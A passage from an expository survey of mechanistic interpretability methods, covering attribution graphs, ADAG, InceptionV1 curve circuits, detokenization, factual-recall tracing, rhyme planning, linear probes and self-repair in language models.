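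Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced back from the sum of the five highest logits and kept the 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of it. From these they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that match those in Claude: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's answer in a way that fitted the group's label. When they suppressed "Texas", for example, the model named the capitals of other states.

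Two different models, studied with different units, gave strikingly similar circuits. However, the researchers already knew which groups to look for, and they set aside more than 90% of the neurons they had found. The groups are also less uniform than their labels suggest. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in "say Austin" promotes words that end in "un".

Some neurons still had a clear role of their own. Arora and colleagues varied the strength of the most important neuron in the "say a capital" group on 50 questions about state capitals. On most of them, changing this neuron alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

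### Describing features by their causes and effects

Much of the work is interpreting the graph after it is complete. According to *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025), an experienced researcher can need about two hours to interpret the graph for a single prompt. Researchers usually label a feature by reading passages that activate it and checking which tokens it directly promotes.

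Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, argue that this can miss causes and effects at other positions in the text. They found that the eight preceding tokens explained the activity of MLP neurons well only in the first three layers. Their system, ADAG, therefore gives each neuron two profiles. One records how much each token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation m, and the other how much the neuron contributed to each of the top logits:

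contribution of token i = x_i · ∂m/∂x_i

contribution to logit j = m · ∂logit_j/∂m

Here x_i is the token's embedding. In the invented graph, "Colosseum" would contribute 10 to "ancient building", which would contribute 0.1 to "Rome", so the profiles of "ancient building" would show that the token activates it strongly but that it hardly affects the answer. The software calculates the first profile, which describes the neuron's causes, backward from the neuron to the tokens. It also calculates the second profile backward, from the logits to the neuron, even though that profile describes the neuron's effects.

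ADAG then groups neurons with similar profiles, using the harmonic mean of their input and output similarities. A pair of neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 scores 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. This helps separate neurons that respond to the same words but have opposite effects. Language models then write a description of each group, and the system scores each description by how well another model can predict the group's profiles from it alone.

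The researchers compared these descriptions with a human expert's for eight groups in the Dallas circuit. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, the two sets did about equally well at describing inputs (0.77 and 0.78), but the automatic descriptions were better at describing effects on the output (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison covers only one well-understood circuit, and a language model did the scoring.

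When ADAG analysed the state-capital questions from start to finish, it sorted the neurons into 64 groups. Arora and colleagues switched off the groups one at a time, and most had little effect on the answer. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Switching off another group, which suppressed the names of southern capitals, raised the probability of "Austin" to 98.4 per cent.

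They also applied ADAG to a behaviour that researchers had not already traced. In the prompt, a user complains that the model has been giving "ridiculous" advice, says they have forgotten which of five leftover pills to take, and asks for a quick answer. Llama sometimes recommends taking all five. ADAG found a group of neurons that responds to "pills" and steers the model toward safer advice. Switching it off raised the share of harmful answers from 28 to 88 per cent, although about a fifth of all answers became incoherent. A second group responds to the word "ridiculous", and doubling its strength raised the share of harmful answers to 90 per cent.

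## The case for starting at the input

Path patching, ACDC and attribution graphs all start from an output the researcher has chosen. She can also start at the input, work out what the first layer does with the text or image, and use that to explain the second layer.

A researcher who starts at the input already knows what the first components work with. A first-layer neuron in an image classifier takes in pixels, and a first-layer attention head in a language model takes in token embeddings. If she establishes that some first-layer neurons respond to edges, she can describe the second layer in terms of edges instead of pixels. She can then use what she learns about the second layer to describe the third, and so on.

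A search that starts at the input also doesn't depend on one chosen output. A trace back from the output "Rome" finds only components that affect that output, while a survey of the early layers can find ones that nobody thought to look for. For example, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes neurons in image classifiers that respond where fine detail gives way to coarse detail. These were more of a surprise than curve detectors, which neuroscientists had already found in the visual cortex of animals.

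### Early vision in InceptionV1

The clearest success of this approach is an account of how InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, detects simple shapes. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published it in 2020 and 2021 in a series of articles called Circuits. They began with the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers, where circuits are only a few layers deep. The features become more complex from layer to layer:

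1. The first layer mostly detects edges at particular angles and contrasts between colours.
2. The second has edge detectors that respond whichever side of the edge is dark. Each combines first-layer detectors for opposite patterns.
3. The third combines edges into lines, corners and tiny curves.
4. The fourth detects larger curves, small circles and triangles.
5. The fifth detects spirals, the boundaries of objects and some very small heads.

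The researchers read many of these connections directly from the weights. A neuron in this kind of network applies the same small grid of weights everywhere in the image, so its weights from an earlier neuron show where that neuron's pattern has to appear. For example, a neuron might give a weight of 2 each to an upward-slope detector on its left, a horizontal-edge detector in the middle and a downward-slope detector on its right, then subtract 3 from the total. A complete arch gives 6 − 3 = 3, and an arch with one side missing gives 4 − 3 = 1. Anyone who knows what the three detectors respond to can see from the weights that this neuron detects arches.

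In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their account of InceptionV1's curve detectors by building a network with weights they designed by hand. On artificial curves of various sizes and angles, its neurons responded much as InceptionV1's did. This is a harder test than faithfulness, because a circuit in a faithfulness test still uses the model's own weights. The findings may also apply to other networks, since *Curve Detectors* reports that every vision model the team had explored in detail contained neurons that detect curves.

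However, the researchers did not work purely forward. They studied what the curve neurons respond to before they published an explanation of how edges produce that response, and they examined each neuron's connections to both the previous and next layers. So they often knew both stages and used the weights to work out the step between them. Their work is good evidence that early layers are easy to explain, but weaker evidence that a researcher can infer a later stage from an earlier one.

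In the fifth layer, many neurons also had no simple description in terms of shapes but were not yet specific to any kind of object. In 2020, the group estimated that it understood about 80 per cent of early vision, but only about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons. It had missed some features even in the early layers. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find additional curve detectors that were not apparent from individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations in terms of features that are mostly inactive on any given input.

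### Joining word pieces

The early layers of a language model also have to combine small units into larger ones. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama 2's tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these tokens means anything like "north" or "east", so the model has to put the word together before it can use its meaning. Researchers call this detokenization, and *From Tokens to Words* (2024) presents evidence that it is a core process in language models.

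Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, explain part of it in GPT-2 from the weights alone, without running the model. The input to the first layer is just a token embedding plus an embedding for the token's position. The score that determines how much a head attends from one token to an earlier one therefore splits into separate terms for tokens, for positions and for mixtures of the two. The term for the two tokens is

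token term = (e_i · W · e_j) / (σ_i σ_j)

Here e_i and e_j are the embeddings of the current and earlier tokens, W combines the head's query and key weights, and σ_i and σ_j come from layer normalization. In one head, the earlier token with the highest score for the current token "tarian" is "Liber" (as in "Libertarian"), and for "iens" it is "sap" (as in "sapiens"). The position terms favour nearby tokens. Together, the token scores and position terms lead a head to attend to a piece of the same word just before the current token.

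This is the closest counterpart in a language model to reading InceptionV1's weights, but it covers only where first-layer heads attend. From the second layer on, the input also includes the outputs of earlier components, so the researcher can't list every possible input in advance.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to find out how Llama 2 7B combines the pieces of a word. They split single-token words into two tokens and compared the residual stream near the end of the network with the one the unsplit word produces, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. "Po" and "or" scored 0.91, while "err" and "or" scored 0.48.

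These two words have the same second piece, so the difference must come from what attention brings over from the first. Across 6,409 such pairs, patching the attention output in layer 1 (counting from zero) from the successful word into the failed one closed 53 per cent of the gap. For pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food", this patch closed 1 per cent of the gap, but patching the MLP output in the same layer closed 53 per cent. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention passes on a signal about the first piece and the MLP combines it with the second. They found the same two steps in twelve models, although in some the process takes up to ten layers.

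This study also relied on a known later stage. Busigin and Pinter could recognize a successful combination because they knew the model's internal representation of the whole word, and they left out words with no single-token form. A researcher tracing forward from ordinary text would often have no such representation to compare against. She would need one early, because *Token Erasure* found that the last position of a multi-token word loses information about the word's tokens within the early layers.

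### Carrying a decomposition forward

Other methods split the network's activations into parts and follow each part toward the output. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the residual stream at every position into parts that add up to the whole, such as one part for each input token. It carries these parts through the network while holding the attention patterns and MLP neuron activations at their original values.

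With its attention pattern fixed, a head can process each part separately. An MLP neuron is more difficult because all the parts together determine its activation. DePass divides its output according to how strongly each part drives the neuron:

share of part m = exp(r_m) / Σ exp(r)

Here r_m is the dot product of part m with the neuron's input weights, and the sum runs over all the parts. If r_m is 2 for "Colosseum" and 0 for "in", then "Colosseum" gets 88 per cent of the neuron's output and "in" gets 12 per cent.

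The parts always add up to the model's actual residual stream. Hong and colleagues offer this as a guarantee of faithfulness, but any shares that add up to one would give the same total, and in this example "in" gets 12 per cent of the credit even though it contributes nothing. Their masking experiments are better evidence of faithfulness. In Llama 2 7B, disabling the heads and neurons that DePass ranked highest reduced accuracy more than disabling those that other methods ranked highest, including a gradient-based one.

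Hong and colleagues rank components by how much each adds to the logit of a chosen answer. They reason backward from a known output to its causes, although the calculation itself runs forward. They score all the components at once, without searching from one stage to the next.

In another experiment, they did reason forward. They split the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B into a part that identifies the language of the text and a remainder, then traced both forward to the output. The prompts asked, in several languages, for the native language of the mathematician Thomas Joannes Stieltjes. The remainder led to words like "Dutch" and "Holland" regardless of the prompt's language. The language part led to common words in the prompt's language, such as "nicht" for German.

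*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a related method to find circuits. The method takes an attention head as the source and splits every later activation into the part that comes from the source and the rest. For the source itself, the first part is its output on the prompt minus its average output.

Unlike DePass, this method also splits the queries and keys that determine attention. Suppose the source supplies 2 of a key that totals 3, and 1 of a query that totals 4. Before scaling, the attention score is 3 × 4 = 12. The method credits the source with 2 × 1 = 2 and assigns the remaining 10 to everything else. But removing the source would lower the score to 1 × 3 = 3, a drop of 9.

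Although this calculation runs forward, the search runs backward:

1. Make the model's output the target.
2. For each head upstream of the target, calculate forward to find how much of the target comes from that head.
3. Add the heads with the largest contributions to the circuit and remove any that turn out to be unnecessary.
4. Make the most important heads the new targets and repeat.

Wang and colleagues followed the same order by hand. On indirect object identification, the first round of the search found the name movers and the heads that work against them. The whole search took seconds, while ACDC often took hours.

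### The cost of each pass

Each calculation in step 2 takes about as much work as one forward pass, and the algorithm repeats it for every source it tests. Forward-mode differentiation, which calculates how a small change in one source affects everything downstream, also needs one pass per source. Reverse mode, or backpropagation, instead needs one pass per target.

Suppose a signal passes through three stages, with tables of gradients J₁, J₂ and J₃. Their product J₃J₂J₁ gives the effect of every source on every target. Forward mode picks out one source with a vector v and multiplies from the right, as J₃(J₂(J₁v)). Reverse mode picks out one target with a vector u and multiplies from the left, as ((uᵀJ₃)J₂)J₁. The values are the same, as with the edges of an attribution graph, but the numbers of passes differ:

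| What the researcher wants to know | Forward-mode passes | Reverse-mode passes |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of 5,000 early features on one logit | 5,000 | 1 |
| Effects of one early feature on 5,000 later features | 1 | 5,000 |
| Effects of 5,000 early features on 5,000 later ones | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Forward mode therefore takes less computation for tracing everything that one early feature affects. It is a poor way to find which of thousands of features matter for "Rome". DePass can follow many sources in a single pass, but the pass takes more computation and memory as the number of parts grows. To separate the neurons of a 10,000-neuron MLP, it has to carry 10,001 parts at every position, one for each neuron and one for the rest of the stream.

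### Branching

Even when the calculations take little compute, the researcher has to decide which effects to follow. An early feature can affect many later ones, most of them irrelevant to the behaviour she wants to explain. If each feature affects 20 others at the next stage, a single starting feature leads to 20 routes after one step, 400 after two and 3.2 million after five. If only one of the 20 matters at each step, only one of the 3.2 million five-step routes is relevant.

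Many of these routes would pass through the same features, so she would have far fewer than 3.2 million features to examine. But real networks can be more densely connected than this example. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026), Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues calculate that a 100-token prompt in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads gives a graph of 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges, or almost 800 edges per node.

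Tracing backward involves just as many routes, but the researcher can drop components that have little effect on the output. A researcher who starts at the input can measure how strongly one feature drives the next, but this measurement may be misleading, as with "ancient building" in the invented attribution graph. She could choose branches by their effect on "Rome", but then she would be relying on the output.

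Olah, Cammarata and colleagues avoided this problem in InceptionV1 because they tried to account for all the neurons in the early layers, not to find the cause of a particular output, so no branch was irrelevant. This was feasible with 1,056 neurons but would be much harder with the 10 million features in Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder.

### Networks with mostly zero weights

One way to reduce branching is to train a network with fewer connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Reducing the number of branches at each step from 20 to 3 would leave 243 routes after five steps instead of 3.2 million.

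The resulting circuits are about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. One of them closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. At the opening mark, the first MLP produces one signal that indicates a quotation mark is present and another that indicates whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal as a key to find the mark and the second as a value to copy its type to the last token. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

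Gao and colleagues hoped that researchers could eventually find such circuits by following the edges, without choosing a task first. To see how realistic this is, they counted the edges between each circuit's components and the rest of the network:

| Task | Edges to the rest of the network | Prospects without task data, according to Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | Optimistic |
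| Counting nested brackets | 283, plus 1,217 for components they left out of their description | Likely to be difficult |
| Tracking a variable's type | 100 | May be difficult |

Only the string circuit looked traceable, although the researchers had picked all three circuits for their apparent simplicity. They had found the circuits by removing components while keeping the model's error on the task low, which again depends on a chosen output. The models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce frontier models.

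Understanding a circuit did let researchers reason forward to behaviour they had not yet tested. The bracket circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding tokens. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), is more encouraging about reading weights without a task. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. But a weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so a researcher who understands one weight may still not know which branch to follow.

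### The role of early layers in the s-Trace

Branching would also matter less if a small, stable set of early components largely determined a model's predictions. Kervadec and colleagues found some evidence for this in ten language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They looked for small subgraphs, called s-Traces, that reproduce the full model's predictions, and found that about 0.1 per cent of the edges was enough to recover the most likely next token. In Qwen3-14B, about 80 per cent of the edges in a subgraph of this size came from the early and early-middle layers.

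Many of the same components also appeared on different prompts. For two random prompts, about half the components in either subgraph were in both. This supports the idea that explaining the early layers once could help with many later traces.

However, Kervadec and colleagues found these subgraphs by starting at the last token in the last layer and repeatedly adding the available edge that supplied the largest share of its target's input. The smallest subgraphs consisted almost entirely of edges in the final layers, and the proportion in early layers rose sharply only once the subgraphs reached about 0.01 per cent of the edges. The scores measure the size of each contribution, not the effect of changing it, and Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that they do not directly guarantee causal importance. The result suggests that much of the computation behind a prediction happens early in the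 network, but a researcher who starts at "Colosseum" would still need to tell which of its many early effects lead to "Rome".

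## The case for working from both ends or from the middle

A researcher can trace a few steps back from the output and a few steps forward from the input, then try to connect the two, as molecular biologists and biochemists did when their work converged on RNA. Each trace limits what the unknown middle can be, because the earlier stages must be able to produce it and the later stages must be able to use it.

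Working from both ends can also shorten the search. In the earlier branching example, five steps from the input gave 3.2 million routes. If each feature has 20 causes as well as 20 effects, two steps forward and three steps back give only 400 + 8,000 = 8,400 routes. But the researcher has to recognize when the two sides have met, which is easier if she can tell what a state in the middle represents. She can then start from that state and trace both its causes and its effects.

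The main example is factual recall, as when a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The prompt gives a subject (the Space Needle) and a relation (location), and the model has to supply the attribute (Seattle).

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the activations that matter most to such answers in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

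1. Run the prompt normally and save all the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activation at one layer and position.

The effect of that activation is the probability of the right answer in the third run minus its probability in the second.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Restoring late layers at the last token of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, because the model produces its answer there. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

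A restored activation reflects everything computed before it, so these numbers don't show which layers produced the effect. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the MLPs at the subject's last token frozen at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring higher layers still did. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up the subject's properties, and proposed that later attention heads copy the result to the end of the prompt.

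They also rewrote the weights of a single MLP to change a fact, for example so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris. On one benchmark, 99.8 per cent of such edits worked. However, Peter Hase and colleagues later showed that edits can succeed in layers other than the ones where tracing locates the fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact in the edited layer.

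Causal tracing works backward from the answer, but it goes directly to a state in the middle and skips the stages between. It did not explain how the subject's last token comes to hold the information or how the model selects the attribute requested in the prompt.

### The three steps of factual recall

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied both questions in GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word is "Apple".

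They began at the output. Only attention can bring information from the subject to the last position, so they blocked attention between the two, a method they call attention knockout. They set a head's score for a chosen position to minus infinity before the head turns its scores into weights, which makes that position's weight zero. If a head had weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three positions, blocking the first would leave weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the others. Information blocked in one layer might still get across in a neighbouring one, so they blocked every head in several consecutive layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

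Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35 to 45 per cent, and the effect was largest in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about the relation before information about the subject.

Geva and colleagues next examined what the subject's last token contains when the last position reads from it. They applied the unembedding to the residual stream there and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". To measure how much the model had retrieved, they counted how many of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. The average embedding of the subject's tokens gave only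 4 per cent in GPT-2 XL, so most of this information must come from later components. Switching off early MLPs at that position, ten layers at a time, cut the share by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30 per cent.

To find where the model extracts the attribute, they compared each layer's attention output at the last position with the final answer. The answer was the top token of at least one of these outputs for 68.2 per cent of prompts. With attention to the subject blocked, this fell to 30.2 per cent. The heads were not simply copying the subject's most prominent attribute, because the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own representation. In the order in which the model computes them, the three steps are:

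1. Early MLPs enrich the subject's last token with many of its attributes.
2. Attention carries the relation to the last position.
3. Later attention heads use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject.

Geva and colleagues worked backward from the output to find the second and third steps, asking what the last position reads and which components write the answer. To find the first step, they followed the subject forward from its embeddings. But they knew which position to follow partly because the knockouts had shown that the output depends on the subject.

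Later work complicates this account. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found several independent mechanisms whose contributions to the right answer add up. The first step also varies between models. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), in Qwen-based models early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the subject's last token.

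### The lookup in the middle

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to explain the enrichment step neuron by neuron. They studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football, using 1,500 athletes whose sport the model identified correctly.

The Google DeepMind team started from the output and used path patching to find a few attention heads that write the sport to the last position. The most important, head 16.20, reads it from the last token of the athlete's name. The team combined the head's weights with the unembedding to get a linear classifier, or probe, that reads the sport from the residual stream. Replacing everything after the probe's position with this classifier reduced accuracy only from 100 to 98 per cent. The same probe, applied to earlier layers, was already about 90 per cent accurate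 by layer 6.

Working from the input side, the team found that attention in the first two layers brings the first name to the position of the surname. For athletes with two-token names, they could replace this stage with a sum of one vector for each name and lose little accuracy. They could also remove attention from the later layers at that position. This left a stack of five MLPs, in layers 2 to 6, between the two sides. The team knew that the stack took in two names and produced a sport. The simplified circuit still gave the right sport for about 85 per cent of athletes.

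The Google DeepMind researchers tested two explanations of this stack. The simpler one was that individual neurons each recognize a combination of names and immediately write the associated facts. A neuron could do this by computing

output = ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1)

where each name is 1 if present and 0 if not. The output is 1 only for "Michael Jordan". If this explanation were right, the five MLPs could work independently, but cutting the connections between them damaged performance. The same neurons should also have mattered for every fact about Michael Jordan, but across nine facts there was very little correlation. In the neurons that affect the answer most directly, much of the response to the full name was already present in their inputs, so earlier MLPs must have partly combined the names.

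The other explanation had two stages. Early MLPs would scramble each full name into a distinctive code, and later ones would look up the sport for that code. Scrambling would help because simply adding up a number for each name causes false matches. Suppose a neuron receives 3 for "Michael", 1 for "Jordan", 1 for "Tim" and 3 for "Duncan", and responds to totals above 3.5. It responds to the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, but also to anyone called Michael Duncan. Changing the numbers doesn't help, because any neuron of this kind that responds to both players must also respond to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan.

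The MLPs did break up much of this additive structure. But if the early ones only scrambled names, a probe trained on their outputs should have done no better than chance, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. So the researchers rejected the strong form of this explanation too, though they thought a weaker version might be partly right. They found a neuron in layer 5 that distinguishes baseball players from other athletes well, but it accounts for only part of the lookup and also responds to unrelated text.

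Nanda and colleagues think the lookup may have no more interpretable structure because the model has memorized the facts. No general rule links names to sports, so knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help predict George Brett's sport. The lookup therefore doesn't require meaningful intermediate steps. In Darden's terms, the name has no activity-enabling property that suggests a sport, and the sport carries no signature of the name. The two ends determine what the middle has to do, but not how. The study also had only 1,500 facts to use in explaining roughly 50,000 neurons.

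Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the early MLPs as a black box and studying how later circuits use their output. This gives researchers a readable starting point in the middle of the computation, even though the early MLPs remain unexplained.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) has since reported neurons in early layers that appear to stand for particular people or things. Activating one of these neurons at a placeholder token can restore the model's access to facts about that person or thing. The neurons also respond to misspellings and to names in other languages. The evidence is clearest in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in the other six models. Such a neuron would be a useful midpoint within the lookup, but a researcher would still have to explain how the MLPs activate it from the name's tokens.

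Other researchers have built lookups instead of trying to decode them. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) shows that a transformer can recall facts from a specially built MLP, and that swapping in an MLP with different facts has little effect on how well the transformer predicts other words. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives an explicit formula for building more efficient fact-storing MLPs. Like Gamow's cavities, these constructions show how a lookup could work, but not that ordinary training produces the same mechanism.

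### A planned rhyme

A midpoint is more useful when it has identifiable causes and effects. Lindsey and colleagues found such a midpoint while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line that ended "had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers traced back from "rabbit" in the attribution graph and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the second line began. They had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

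From there, they could reason in both directions. They traced back and found that the sound of "it" activates rhyme features, which activate the candidate words. To see the plan's later effects, they made a second graph for the word "like". In it, the same "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which help produce "like". The researchers again calculated the graph backward, but used it to reason forward from the planned word to the line it shapes.

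The researchers tested the plan by suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and activating "green", a feature from another poem. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" alone also changed the words leading up to the rhyme so that they suited "habit". In a random sample of 25 other poems, the model ended the line with the word they injected 70 per cent of the time. After a line about the moon's "gentle light", for example, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of a line ending in "night".

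Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have missed some of the features.

### A probe as the target

The poem's midpoint emerged from a trace that began at the output. A researcher can also choose a midpoint in advance. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, trained linear probes to detect toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, and then used each probe's score as the target of an attribution graph. The score is

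score = θ · x

where x is the residual stream and θ is the direction that the probe has learned. They call this concept-targeted attribution. The calculation is the same as for a logit, with θ in place of the token's unembedding vector.

Starting from the middle helps when a model represents something that doesn't appear in its output. For example, if a prompt quotes an insult from a harassment report and ends with "the platform", the model might continue with "removed". A graph traced back from "removed" might not show how the model detected the insult, but a graph traced back from a toxicity score computed from the model's activations can.

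For each prompt, Palit and colleagues made one graph for the probe and another for the next token. They then removed features that appeared in only one graph, or those that appeared in both. The results for two concepts in Gemma-2-2B were:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
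| Only in the next token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and producing a token depend on separate mechanisms. The toxicity results fit this conclusion well, but the way the features were selected makes some separation likely, because a feature that appears only in the probe's graph is one that the other graph did not identify as important for the next token. Features that appear in both graphs also had a large effect on the scores, especially for truthfulness. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features found only in the probe's graph did not lower the truthfulness score.

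### Testing a midpoint

Training a probe for truthfulness produces a direction that separates the true training examples from the false ones, whether or not the model represents truth. Tracing the probe's causes can show that it detects something else. One of the most informative features in the truthfulness graphs responds to place names, and the false examples included statements such as "The Capital of France is Berlin". The most informative sentiment feature responds almost identically to positive and negative film reviews, so it probably detects the type of text rather than the opinion. Palit and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may pick up style instead of the intended concept.

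Even if the label is right, the model may not use the information. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui trained probes that could predict a couplet's rhyme from activations at the line break in all three model families they tried, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. But when they patched the activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. In the other models, a researcher who started from the probe would have been working from a midpoint with no demonstrated role in choosing the rhyme.

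*What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations, can change the rhyme in many models. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ma and Rui, because later layers can respond to an added signal even if the model doesn't normally depend on a signal of that kind. Patching in activations from another prompt is a closer test of what the model normally uses.

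*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard for planning, which requires the representation to help cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a feature for "accountant" should also make the model write "an" instead of "a". The "rabbit" features in Lindsey and colleagues' example meet this standard, since changing them affects both the rhyme and the words before it. However, even the large models the paper tested on couplets seldom planned far ahead, although they often identified a rhyme in advance.

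A researcher can also reduce the risk of imposing her own hypothesis by taking the probe from the model's weights. The Google DeepMind team built a sport probe that reads the residual stream in the same way as head 16.20, so it requires no labelled training examples and is harder to overfit. But the team first had to find that head by tracing back from the answer.

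## Three obstacles to a trace: backup components, attention patterns and unexplained remainders

A trace can stop partway, regardless of where it starts. When a researcher removes a component, a later one sometimes makes up for it, so the removed component looks unimportant. She may also see what information an attention head moved but not why it attended where it did. And a transcoder never reproduces a layer's output completely, so part of the computation has no features to trace.

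### Backup components

To check that they had found every name mover in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They repeated path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads were now supplying the name. They picked the eight with the largest direct effect and labelled them backup heads. In the intact model, four of these behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two mainly copy the subject, which is the wrong answer.

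Researchers call it self-repair when later components make up for a missing one. Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that the network learns to work without them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla trained without dropout.

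The experiment used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, it measured how much every layer directly contributed to the logit of the model's top answer, then replaced one layer's output with its output from other prompts and measured the contributions again. In one example, replacing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention output of layer 20 contribute much more. The late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less.

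In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they restored about 70 per cent of what the removal took away. They were also roughly proportional to the loss. At layer 23, a straight line relating the layer's direct effect to the later compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance. A removal experiment can therefore understate importance most for the components that contribute most.

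An invented example shows how this misleads a backward search. Heads A and C and a backup head raise the logit of "Rome" over "Paris" by 3, 1.2 and 0.2. If the researcher removes A, the backup head makes up 70 per cent of the loss:

| Removed | From A | From C | From backup | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 4.4 | – |
| A | 0 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
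| C | 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| A and backup | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

A contributes two and a half times as much as C but appears less important. If the search discards every head whose removal lowers the output by less than 1, it discards A and keeps C. It then does not trace A's inputs, so it also misses everything upstream that acts only through A. This is a milder form of the OR gate, in which removing one input does not change the output at all. McGrath and colleagues came across self-repair while trying to automate a search similar to ACDC.

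Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether the effect also occurs with single heads and ordinary text. In one experiment, they ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its training data and replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text. They defined the amount of self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

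If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

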